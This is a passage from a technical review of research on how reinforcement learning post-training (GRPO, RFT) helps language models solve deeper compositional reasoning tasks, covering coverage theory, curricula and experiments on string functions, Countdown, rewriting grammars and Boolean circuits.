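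The trap is real for some algorithms, but 1/3 is not a general minimum for how good a base model has to be, because the threshold depends on how the algorithm weights the prompts. The proof pools accepted answers from both prompts, so the prompt on which the model succeeds more often contributes more of them. The paper describes a different training procedure, in which the model retries each prompt until an answer passes. Half of the accepted answers would then come from the prompt 2, where only 1-1 passes, and training would reinforce the right skill from any starting point. GRPO falls in between because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives more weight to the prompt with rarer successes. For large groups, the same calculation gives GRPO a threshold of 1/4.

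### Coverage and the cost of finding a success

The other condition, that correct answers turn up at all, is the subject of theorems about coverage, meaning how much probability a base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y

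π is the base model, and π* is the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. With a pass/fail reward and a small β, C is close to 1/p, where p is the base model's lowest success probability on any prompt. If that prompt needs a chain of 20 steps and the model gets each step right independently with probability 1/2, C is about a million.

Their framework counts two costs separately: how many answers an algorithm samples from the model, and how many of those it sends to the checker. The number of checks can stay small even if coverage is poor, because an algorithm can choose informative answers to check. The number of samples can't. With rewards scaled to at most 1, any algorithm that works on every problem in the class they study must, on some problems, draw a number of samples on the order of at least

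min(C, e^(1/(2β)), e^(β²d/2))

where d is the number of features that the model uses to score answers. The only exception is an algorithm that checks at least an eighth of all possible answers. The proof hides one good answer among many. An algorithm can find it by sampling from the base model about C times, or it can search blindly through parameter settings, which takes a time exponential in d. The middle term reflects the penalty, which limits how far π* can move from the base model.

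Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose sample count is proportional to C times a polynomial in the other quantities. For problems of this kind, the number of samples needed therefore depends almost entirely on coverage, and a better training algorithm can't remove this dependence.

The lower bound is a worst case with a single prompt and a single hidden answer, so there are no easier problems to learn from and no partial progress to build on. The proofs also assume that training adjusts only a linear function of fixed features, as when a developer trains just the last layer of a network. The researchers show that if the algorithm can return to a partial answer and explore from there one step at a time, coverage of single tokens can replace coverage of whole answers, under a further assumption about the optimal policy. For a chain with even odds at each step,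 the relevant coefficient would then be about 2 per step instead of a million for the whole chain.

### What pretraining covers

Whether pretraining provides good coverage is the question of Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*. Instead of the single worst case, they use a "coverage profile", which depends on the sampling budget N:

Cov_N = the probability that π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N, when y is drawn from π_ref

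Here π_ref is a reference policy that does the task well. The profile is the share of the reference policy's answers that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy always gives the one correct answer to each of four problems. The model gives that answer with a probability of 20% on three of them and 1 in 2,500 on the fourth. The reference policy is then 5 times as likely as the model to answer each of the first three correctly and 2,500 times as likely on the fourth, so Cov_100 is 25%. Best-of-100 sampling will almost always solve the first three problems but has only a 4% chance of solving the fourth.

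Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. For reinforcement learning, they say only that algorithms such as GRPO are believed to need some form of coverage, and that this is less well understood.

A simple bound links the profile to the KL divergence of the model from the reference policy:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

To reduce the share of uncovered answers to ε this way, N has to be roughly e^(KL/ε). The KL divergence over a whole text can grow in proportion to the text's length, so the bound may require a number of samples exponential in that length.

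Their main theorem shows that next-token prediction often does better. When a model from a class that contains the true distribution is fitted to n training texts, its coverage profile is at most of the order of

(complexity of the class at a fine scale) / (n × ln N) + (complexity at a coarse scale) / n

where complexity means the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the whole class. Neither term contains the length of the text explicitly. In one simple class of models, the KL divergence grows in proportion to length while coverage hardly depends on it. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the researchers also saw coverage get worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving, so a better next-token predictor can be a worse starting point for sampling.

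Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output so rare that it never appears in the training data. A model fitted to those data may give it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite but barely affects coverage, because the output accounts for a tiny share of what the reference policy produces. This also limits what the theorem implies for deep compositions. The theorem's reference policy is the distribution of the pretraining data, which the researchers assume already contain good answers to the task at a reasonable rate. The theorem's conclusion can hold even if the model misses a chain that almost never appears in those data.

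### Replacing one long search with several short ones

Suppose a 20-step task has a 50% chance of success at each step, and the developer also has problems made from its first 5, 10 and 15 steps. The model solves the 5-step problem about once in 32 attempts. Once training has made those steps reliable, it also solves the 10-step problem about once in 32 attempts, because only five steps are still uncertain. The same holds at 15 and 20 steps. Training then needs four searches that each succeed about once in 32 attempts, instead of one that succeeds about once in a million. This works even in the theoretical model of Barzilai and colleagues, where learning one step does not help with any other.

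If the steps share a skill, practice on the short problems also makes the later steps more accurate, which shortens the later searches further.

In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for tasks in which the same unknown rule is applied at each of T steps, computing a new state from the current state and the next input symbol. Examples include modular arithmetic and checking whether a string fits a pattern. The base model has reasonable coverage of blocks of B steps, with coefficient C_B, but its coefficient for all T steps can be as large as C_B^(T/B). For the 20-step task in blocks of five, C_B is 32 and the full coefficient is 32⁴, about a million.

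Their algorithm divides a long problem into blocks. The model guesses the state at the end of a block until the checker accepts a guess, and that state becomes the start of the next block. The algorithm then trains a new model on the solved blocks and applies it repeatedly to cover the full length. Errors add up across blocks, so an error rate of at most B/(4T) per block is enough to get all T/B blocks right at least three-quarters of the time. The algorithm reaches that rate by boosting. It trains several models in turn, each concentrating on the blocks that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their outputs by vote.

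Up to logarithmic factors, the number of calls to the checker is at most of the order of

d/ε + (T/B) × d × C_ans + d × C_seq

where d measures the complexity of the possible rules and ε is the final error rate. C_ans is the coverage coefficient for getting a block's final state right, and C_seq is the larger coefficient for getting every state in the block right. The number of blocks, T/B, has moved from the exponent to a multiplier.

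This result requires a checker that can verify the outcome of any block, starting from any state. In effect, this means checking intermediate results, so a reward for the final answer to a fixed problem is not enough. A developer who can generate problems of every length, such as shorter lists of operations, has such a checker, but someone with a collection of olympiad problems and their final answers does not. Rajaraman and colleagues also assume that the rule is deterministic and that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, so that any block is itself a valid problem.

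### Mixing depths without a schedule

Developers often train on easy and hard problems together instead of ordering them from easy to hard. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an order can arise by itself. It studies a one-layer Transformer that can already apply a single operation to a state. The prompt lists L operations, and the model must learn to find the right one at each step. It gets a reward only if the final state is correct. At first, it spreads its attention evenly over the list.

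Let Δ be the model's chance of taking the right step minus its chance of landing on any one unrelated state. Under certain conditions, the success rate on chains of length L is about Δ^L, plus a small contribution from guessing, and the strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The first factor makes the signal vanish when the chain almost always fails, and the second makes it fade once the steps are nearly perfect. The table gives the value of this expression, assuming Δ is the same at every length. In the model, however, longer chains start with a lower Δ because attention is spread over more operations.

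| Δ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000000000005 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.0015 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0082 | 0.0067 |

At Δ = 0.5, almost all learning comes from the five-step chains. By Δ = 0.9, the 20-step chains provide a usable signal, and at 0.99 the 40-step chains contribute almost as much as the short ones. For any length L, the signal is strongest at Δ = L/(L + 1), where the whole chain succeeds about 40% of the time.

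Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained only on chains beyond a critical length does no better than guessing, and that its training signal is exponentially small in the chain length L. Supervising each intermediate state avoids the problem, as does training on a mixture of lengths that starts below the critical length. If each length in the mixture is at most a fixed multiple of the one before, the model starts to improve on the next length while the previous one still provides a strong signal. If the jumps are much larger, the model must first become almost perfect on the shorter chains, and by then their signal has nearly faded. Success on the next length therefore stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly.

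Even with large jumps, total training time grows only polynomially with the number of possible states, so the spacing affects training speed but does not bring back the exponential barrier. However, these theorems assume that training follows the exact average gradient. Like the quadratic result, they bound the number of updates but not the number of samples needed to estimate a weak signal.

The researchers also trained two Qwen models with GRPO to multiply numbers of equal length. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when it trained on five-digit numbers alone. In mixtures with small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, accuracy improved on each length in turn and rose above zero on the longest. In mixtures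 with large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the longest stayed at zero. These results show that the gaps matter at a realistic scale, but 1,000 updates are too few to distinguish a long delay from a permanent failure.

Short problems alone may not be enough either. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that training only on the hardest problems failed, as did training only on very simple ones. Models trained on mixtures that included simple problems generalized well to the hardest level, even when the training data contained no problems that hard. Including simple problems still helped when the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the training budget were held fixed.

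The evidence for raising depth is more modest on ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) combines existing problems into compositions. Further training on depth-two problems after ordinary training raised a model's AIME 2024 score by 9.7 percentage points, although some of that gain may come from the additional training itself. In separate runs that each used a single depth, the overall score was 28.1% at depth one, 30.3% at depth two and 29.8% at depth three. Huang and colleagues' theory would not carry over directly, likely because, as they acknowledge, it varies only the length of the chain, while harder natural problems may also require rarer skills, planning or search.

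## Experiments with nested string functions

According to several of the theorems, practice on short problems can make longer ones solvable. Yuan and colleagues tested this on a real language model, using chains built from steps they had taught it.

### Teaching the functions, then the nesting

The 25 functions are all simple edits, such as sorting a string's characters or adding a reversed copy at the end. In the prompts, they have meaningless labels like func_16, so the model cannot infer what a function does from its name.

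The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned the functions in a first stage of rejection fine-tuning (RFT). Each prompt contained the code of one function and a random string of 3 to 10 letters, and the model reasoned in writing about the output. The researchers kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. To reproduce the answers without the code, the model had to memorize what each function's label meant.

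In the second stage, the model never saw code. The researchers split the functions into two groups, trained the model on problems built from one group, and tested it on problems built from the other. The model had practiced every function in the test but had never practiced combining them. A problem's level is the number of functions in it, and the test had 256 problems at each level from 1 to 8.

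Three copies of the first-stage model went through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, one on single functions (Level 1), one on pairs (Level 2) and one on an even mixture of the two. A fourth copy trained on pairs with several rounds of RFT. The paper's main text names GRPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm, but its appendix specifies the DAPO variant, with 16 attempts per problem and no KL penalty.

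### One problem, step by step

Suppose the prompt contains a program that returns func_14(func_2(x)), and the model must give its output when x is "htoek". The model has to recall that func_2 removes vowels and func_14 doubles every character. It must also apply func_2 first, even though func_14 appears first in the text. Removing the vowels gives "htk", and doubling gives "hhttkk". A model that skips func_2 answers "hhttooeekk", and one that stops after func_2 answers "htk".

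The paper includes three models' answers to a Level 3 version of this problem, in which func_10 then alternates lower and upper case. The correct output is "hHtTkK". The first-stage model's response covered only one function, incorrectly described func_14 as the one that alternates case, and gave "hToEk". The model trained on single functions skipped the doubling and answered "hTk". The model trained on pairs first doubled the original string, vowels included, but then identified the mistake, recalculated several times and got the right answer, so at least some of its successes depend on correcting errors along the way.

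Level is only an approximate measure of depth. One printed Level 2 problem joins the outputs of two functions with a plus sign, so neither function takes the other's result as input.

### Results at each level

Training on single functions raised accuracy to about 90% at Level 1 but barely improved it on deeper problems. Training on pairs of functions improved accuracy on pairs and on longer chains that the model had not been trained on. The table compares both results with the accuracy that the product formula predicts if each step is 90% accurate.

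| Level | Predicted from 90% per step | After training on single functions | After training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | under 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 73% | near 0% | 27% to 30% |
| 4 | 66% | near 0% | 15% |

Before the second stage, accuracy was about 5% at Level 3 and 1% at Level 4. With RFT on the same pairs, accuracy reached only 15% at Level 2 and never exceeded 2.6% at Level 3.

The model learned from pairs it could already solve fairly often, and what it learned carried over to chains it rarely solved. If a model solves each pair 15% of the time, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success, so reinforcement learning did not depend on finding a rare success to get started. The training curves cover about 600 updates, each on 16 problems with 16 attempts per problem, for a total of roughly 150,000 attempts.

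### Why 90% per step did not give 81% per pair

A model with 90% accuracy at Level 1 solved fewer than a quarter of the pairs. Errors on single steps cannot explain such a low score, and the model also had trouble handling the nesting.

Yuan and colleagues checked this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to Level 3 problems. The first-stage model, the RFT model and the model trained on single functions ignored the composition in more than half of their answers and misread how the functions fit together in more than 35%. The model trained on pairs never ignored the composition. It answered 28.1% of the problems correctly, and its most common failure, at 55%, was to follow the nesting but get a function wrong.

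These figures also show that steps became a problem once the model could handle the nesting. If the 55% is a share of all answers, the model followed the nesting in 83% of them but reached the right string in only a third of those. This corresponds to about 70% accuracy per step, well below 90%. (If the 55% is a share of the failures, the figure is about 75%.)

The likely reason is that later functions receive unusual strings. Adding a reversed copy to a ten-letter string and then doubling every character produces 40 characters, while the first stage used inputs of at most ten letters. Accuracy on isolated steps therefore overestimates accuracy inside a chain, even when the model correctly identifies the next step.

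He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, prove a bound that describes this effect:

P(chain fails) ≤ C × ε

ε is the error rate on single-step training problems. The coverage factor C measures how much more often an input comes up along correct chains than in single-step training, for the input where this ratio is largest. If inputs are distributed the same way in both, C equals the number of steps, so with a 10% error rate at most 30% of three-step chains fail. If some input is ten times rarer in single-step training, C can be ten times larger, which raises the bound to 300% and guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the model treats a given input the same way wherever it occurs, and this is false for a model that ignores nesting.

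He and colleagues also found the same pattern in another kind of task. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list or a search tree, and another on sequences of these operations, for the same number of updates. Training on single operations often improved those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was largest on a task that required combining results from separate branches. Every model was nearly perfect at that task's single operations, but the accuracy of the one trained only on those fell to almost zero on larger problems. The researchers saw the same difference in a small test with requests that need several software tools.

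### What 1,024 samples found

With more samples per problem, the first-stage model caught up with the model trained on the mixture of single functions and pairs at Levels 1 and 2, but fell further behind it at Levels 3 to 6. At Level 5, the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one sample to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues regard this widening gap as clear evidence of a new skill, and they suggest that studies in which the gap closed had tested tasks the base model could already do.

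The widening gap shows that the first-stage model rarely solved these problems, not that it couldn't solve them. If one model solves a problem 5% of the time and another solves it once in 100,000 attempts, the gap is 5 points with one sample, 99 points with 1,024, and nearly disappears with a million. The researchers chose about 1,000 samples as a practical limit.

The trained model's results at Level 5 are also uneven. Since the first-stage model's score on hard problems stayed near zero, the trained model must have solved about a quarter of them within 1,024 samples. With a 4% chance per sample on every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them. Its successes must therefore be concentrated on some of the chains, probably those made of easier functions. For example, reversing the order of words leaves a string without spaces unchanged, while another function rearranges every character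 by a fixed rule.

### Transfer to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues used the number puzzle Countdown to test whether practice at nesting string functions helps with another task. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, given 95, 14 and 18, the player can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14.

The researchers first used RFT to teach a model the basic skills of both string functions and Countdown. This model solved about 17% of three-number Countdown puzzles. Further reinforcement learning on single string functions raised the figure to about 20%, and reinforcement learning on a mixture of single functions and nested pairs raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on the mixture solved about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. None of the models had any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had learned to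 nest string functions but not the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

Training on single functions gave only a small gain, so the improvement is not just a general effect of more reinforcement learning. It suggests that practice on pairs taught the model a broader skill than reading nested function calls, such as keeping track of intermediate results. But the gain was modest in absolute terms, and success on three-number puzzles was already not rare before this training.

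### New structures and longer problems

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, object that Yuan's levels conflate a problem's length with its structure. Adding a function makes a problem longer, so success at Level 3 may only mean that the model can repeat a familiar procedure more times. They distinguish this from the ability to build an unfamiliar structure of the same length.

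They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers, then tested them on larger puzzles. With 32 attempts, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) solved 2% of five-number puzzles before training and 68% after. On six-number puzzles, it improved from 1% to 41%.

To test new structures, they removed every puzzle built on the form A/B + C or any of 14 related four-number forms from the training set. They then gave the base model and the trained model 1,024 attempts at each of ten test puzzles per form. The table shows how often each model correctly used the required form in those 10,240 attempts per form.

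| Form withheld from training | Base model | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/B + C/D | 24 | 7,159 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

This is some of the strongest evidence that training can make a very rare composition common without ever rewarding it. For A/(B + C) + D, the base model's average rate was probably below 0.03%, and the trained model's was 6%. The base model wrote expressions of these forms, but rarely for puzzles that needed them. Its overall scores were not far from random guessing, so its few successes may have been partly luck. Park and colleagues consider their results compatible both with the view that training added a skill and with the view that it brought one out.

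Puzzles of the same length also differed in difficulty. On four-number puzzles with division as the main operation, the smallest model's answers were right 88% of the time when they divided one pair of numbers by another, but 61% of the time when they divided a single number by an expression of three, as in A/(B − C/D). To write an expression like A/(B − C/D), the model has to write the division sign before it has worked out the longer part. When the researchers had a model write the operation before both of its operands, the disadvantage of having the longer part on the right mostly disappeared.

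Easy puzzles alone were not enough to train the smallest model. All three runs on three-number puzzles failed, as did all three that left out the hardest four-number forms. Three runs on only four-number puzzles succeeded. The reward included 0.1 for correct formatting, and in the failed runs the model never progressed beyond earning it with correctly formatted wrong answers. Short problems therefore help only if training gives the model an incentive to solve them correctly.

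### What the starting model had practiced

The benefit of reinforcement learning also depends on whether the starting model has already trained on compositions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (first titled *From Atomic to Composite*), Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied questions about invented people. Some facts were in the biographies used for training, and others appeared only in the prompt. A composite question requires both kinds. For example, it might ask for the occupation of someone's business partner when only the prompt identifies the partner and the model has memorized the partner's occupation from the biographies.

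A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on worked answers to composite questions scored 90% on familiar sequences of relations but 18% when a question included a relation it had not practiced. A second model, trained separately on memorized facts and on facts in the prompt, scored 35% and 24% on the same two kinds of question. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 composite questions then nearly doubled the second model's scores. Models that had reached similar starting scores through a little composite training gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning.

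As the number of samples increased, the lead from reinforcement learning persisted up to 512 samples for the model that had practiced the skills separately, but disappeared by 32 for the model that had trained on composite questions. Among questions that the first model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, the first mistake moved from about a fifth of the way through the chain to nearly three-quarters.

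When a model fails a problem 512 times, this only shows that its success rate is probably below 0.6%, so Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that reinforcement learning created a mechanism that had been absent. The separate training was also less elementary than the word "atomic" suggests, because it included chains of two to five facts from the same source. The model had already practiced chaining, so it only had to learn to switch sources.

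Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, report the clearest case of gains that vanish with more samples. In one test, a model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions longer than those in its training data. Fine-tuning on examples gave 11.0% accuracy with one sample, and adding reinforcement learning (GRPO) raised it to 18.6%. With ten samples, the models with and without GRPO both scored 23.8%, so reinforcement learning mainly made the right answer more likely to appear in the first sample. Both models had already trained on many worked compositions, so the result agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found for models with composite training.

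Training on mathematics problems also transfers to greater depth, though not from near-total failure. *Composition-RL* links two problems by making a number in the second depend on the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% for one trained on the original problems. The link itself appears to matter, since putting two unrelated problems in one prompt gave worse results on standard benchmarks than ordinary training, and supplying the intermediate answer removed the benefit.

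### Could the model already compose?

Yuan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) name their use of artificial tasks as a limitation, because real skills are harder to separate and they combine in more varied ways. They also do not claim that a model must know the single steps before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. Whether a model can learn both at once remains an open question.

A more serious objection is that Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included a great deal of code with nested function calls, so the model may have been able to compose functions long before the experiment. The first stage may even have hidden this ability. Each of its 116,000 examples involved exactly one function, and training on them could easily have given the model an unintended habit of discussing one function and stopping. Reinforcement learning on pairs would then have undone that habit.

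RFT's failure is evidence against this explanation. If the model already had the skill but wasn't using it, training on its own correct answers to pairs should have brought the skill back into use, but accuracy on new pairs reached only 15%. This evidence is not decisive, because some functions leave certain strings unchanged. A model that ignores a function in such a case still gets the right answer, and RFT then trains it to imitate the faulty reasoning. GRPO can penalize the same shortcut on problems where it gives a wrong answer.

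A direct test would be to give the original Llama model the code for two functions and ask for the output of one nested in the other. If it usually succeeded, it could already follow nesting, and the second stage taught it at most to do so with memorized functions. Another test would be to tell the first-stage model which function to apply first. Neither test would show how much practice with composition Llama had in pretraining, which is unknown because its developer, Meta, has not published the training data.

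## Experiments where everything in pretraining is known

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about Llama's pretraining by generating all the data themselves and training a small model from scratch. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, an expanded version of their study mentioned earlier. They used an artificial task in which a program can check every step the model writes.

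### Rewriting words by known rules

The task uses words made from the 20 letters a to t. Each letter has one to three rules, and each rule pairs the letter with a string of two to six letters that belongs to no other rule. For example, a goes with "qs", q goes with "nd" and s goes with "iq". An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction replaces a string with its letter.

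During reinforcement learning, the model gets a word and a target letter and has to reduce the word to that letter. For the word "ndiq" and the target a, three contractions are enough:

1. Replace "nd" with q, which gives "qiq".
2. Replace "iq" with s, which gives "qs".
3. Replace "qs" with a.

The model was a Transformer about a hundredth the size of a 4-billion-parameter language model. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next token in random chains of 5 to 50 legal moves, which were not chosen to reach any target. Each line applied one expansion or contraction. The base model had therefore trained on single moves and series of moves, but not on worked solutions or on lines that applied two rules at once.

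An answer earns a reward of 1 if each line starts with the last word of the previous line and the last line ends with the target, and 0 otherwise. The checker doesn't test whether each rewrite is legal, so an answer that replaced an arbitrary word with the target in one illegal line would also earn 1.

### Solutions that do not fit

Abdulsalam and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens and defined difficulty relative to that limit. A solution with one contraction per line fits at difficulty 1 but is too long at difficulties 2 to 5, by more steps at each level.

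The paper illustrates this with a limit of three lines. The word "bbimrgdg" takes four contractions to reduce to b: "imr" to q, "gd" to j, "bb" to s, and finally "sqjg" to b. A model can finish in three lines only by merging steps. It could contract "imr" and "gd" in the same line, which the researchers call a parallel contraction because neither step depends on the other. Or it could use what they call a macro contraction, going from "bbqjg" straight to b without writing "sqjg".

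With 1,024 samples per problem, the base model did worse at each level until it solved nothing:

| Difficulty | Base model, pass@1024 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After GRPO, the model solved problems at difficulties 4 and 5 with only 16 samples, although the paper shows its scores only as curves.

The base model's scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, so each level may have had as few as 16 problems. In that case, a score of zero means no success in 16,384 attempts, which puts the average success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. During training, the researchers sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each position. If they tested the base model this way too, the sampling may have given some solutions a probability of exactly zero.

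The base model also failed more than a third of the problems at difficulty 1, where the solution fits. It probably failed because its pretraining chains moved at random, and random legal moves rarely lead to a chosen letter. Its few successes at difficulties 2 and 3 suggest that it already merged steps occasionally, legally or not.

### From single steps to merged ones

Because a program can classify every line, the researchers could track what changed during training. GRPO first made single contractions more reliable. The model then began to produce legal merged steps, both parallel and macro, and reused them on other problems until it had a stable set.

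RFT improved quickly at first and then leveled off. The model trained with RFT produced varied output, including many lines that were not single contractions, but most of these lines were illegal. The model trained with GRPO wrote fewer illegal lines, and a growing share of its unusual steps were legal shortcuts.

Both methods used the same prompts, batch size, KL penalty and groups of four answers, so the main difference was how they treated failures. Suppose n of the G answers in a group succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the step gives

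√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The square root is positive whenever a group contains both successes and failures. GRPO therefore reinforces steps that are more common among the successes than among the failures for the same prompt, and suppresses steps that are less common.

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an illegal shortcut appears in one of the successes and in both failures. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the shortcut's advantages sum to −1, and GRPO makes it less likely. RFT keeps only the two successes and trains the model to imitate everything in them, including the shortcut.

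Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited fresh samples and very small updates, RFT changes the model in the same direction as training that directly raises the average reward. The gap therefore doesn't mean that RFT pursues the wrong goal. They attribute it to real training repeatedly imitating small batches, which can include bad steps along with good ones.

GRPO would also reinforce an illegal step that reliably leads to the target, because such a step would be more common among successes than failures. The reward therefore did not guarantee the spread of legal shortcuts observed in the experiment.

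### An outside comparison of GRPO and RFT

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. In each problem, the model has to filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then compute a result such as their count or median. RFT trained on answers sampled once from the base model and used the best of nine settings for each set of prompts, while GRPO used a single recipe. With the same prompts and the same number of sampled answers, GRPO scored 8.4 points higher than RFT on easy problems and 9.2 points higher on a mixture.

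On a third set, limited to prompts that the base model solved sometimes but not always, GRPO led by 10.9 points. The lead shrank by 3.2 points when RFT sampled new answers from the improved model in three rounds, so outdated samples explain part of it. The rest may not come entirely from learning from failures, because GRPO drew new samples 300 times instead of three.

Better selection did not widen the range of solved problems. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98% of them, and the models trained with GRPO solved about 96%. Chaudhry concludes that GRPO made occasional successes reliable. GRPO can therefore clearly outperform RFT even on a task where it only amplifies what the base model can already do.

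### Chained contractions in pretraining

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data, using a weight that made contractions more likely wherever they were possible. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all equally likely by default, the next move is a contraction 25% of the time. A weight of 4 raises this to 4/7, or 57%.

A higher weight produces more contractions overall and more of them in a row. To separate these effects, the researchers pretrained another model on data with about the same share of contractions as at weight 2, but with fewer of them in a row.

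Models pretrained at a low weight never reliably learned to merge steps during GRPO, and higher weights led to earlier and more frequent merging. The model with the matched share of contractions behaved like one pretrained at weight 1, not weight 2. Merging therefore depended on practice with chained contractions rather than on how often contractions occurred overall.

This finding also means that the merged steps were only partly new. The model had already practiced making one contraction after another during pretraining, and GRPO taught it to compress such series into single lines. The experiment therefore does not show a model learning to chain steps that it had only practiced separately.

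### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

In the grammar, each merged step always involves the same strings of letters, so the small model might have memorized the useful ones. The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which Qwen3-4B had to simplify Boolean circuits, series of logical operations on true or false values. XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B XOR B is always false.

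Suppose a circuit computes g₁ = B XOR B and then g₂ = A XOR g₁. The step-by-step solution first replaces g₁ with 0 (false) and then g₂ with A. The shortcut replaces A XOR (B XOR B) with A in one line.

The prompts used meaningless tokens for the operations and new variable names for every problem. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one operation at a time, without showing it any of the shortcuts the researchers later analyzed. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

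Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fit within the limit. It rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, with 16 samples, it solved 27 of 40 circuits when it had to save one line, 20 of 40 when it had to save two, 6 of 40 when it had to save three, and 4 of 40 when it had to save four. A program checked every line, and none of these solutions relied on an illegal step.

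The next table shows how often the trained model used four shortcuts correctly on test circuits where they applied. X and Y stand for any expression.

| Shortcut | Required during GRPO | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

Memorized strings can't explain the first two results, because the variable names differed each time. The third result shows transfer to a shortcut that no training problem required, though nine circuits are a small sample. This shortcut closely resembles the required ones, since all three remove a part that is always true or always false. The model never used the last shortcut, which works differently.

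Qwen's pretraining data are not known, so this test lacks the main advantage of the grammar. The model might have worked out that one of the tokens meant XOR and then used algebra it already knew. But the last shortcut is absorption, a textbook rule that a model relying on general knowledge of Boolean algebra should have used at least occasionally. As with the string functions, GRPO may also have partly undone a habit from fine-tuning, in this case removing one operation per line.

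### What the token limit tests

At difficulties 2 to 5 in the grammar, a model that made every single contraction correctly would still fail, because its answer would not fit in the space allowed. The base model's scores of zero therefore show that it rarely found a shorter procedure, not that errors multiply as chains get longer. The study is mainly evidence that reinforcement learning can discover shorter procedures.

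The multiplication of small probabilities may still contribute to the base model's failures. If the model wrote a suitable merged line 1% of the time and a problem needed three of them, its chance of success would be at most one in a million. GRPO could first reinforce merging on problems that need only one such line. This explanation would fit the drop in the base model's scores from difficulty 2 to difficulty 4, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it.

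A higher token limit would probably help the models before GRPO. In the Boolean test, the fine-tuned model solved nearly every circuit that fit within the limit, so with more tokens it might well have solved many of the longer ones step by step.

### Known pretraining with depth as the difficulty

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested depth more directly in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then tested it on problems with up to 20. They counted a solution as correct only if every intermediate quantity and the final answer were right, which excludes lucky guesses.

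With 128 samples, the base model solved nearly all problems in its pretraining range of 2 to 10 operations, some of those with 11 to 14, and almost none of those with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty. None of the runs raised pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, although pass@1 improved. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20. Training only on problems with 17 to 20 operations hardly raised the average reward.

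These results support the claim that training can start at depths where successes are uncommon and that its gains can carry over to greater depths, where the base model almost always fails. They do not show how rare the base model's successes were at those greater depths. If the problems were all equally hard, a pass@128 of 1% would mean about one success in 13,000 samples, which is far more common than one in a billion.

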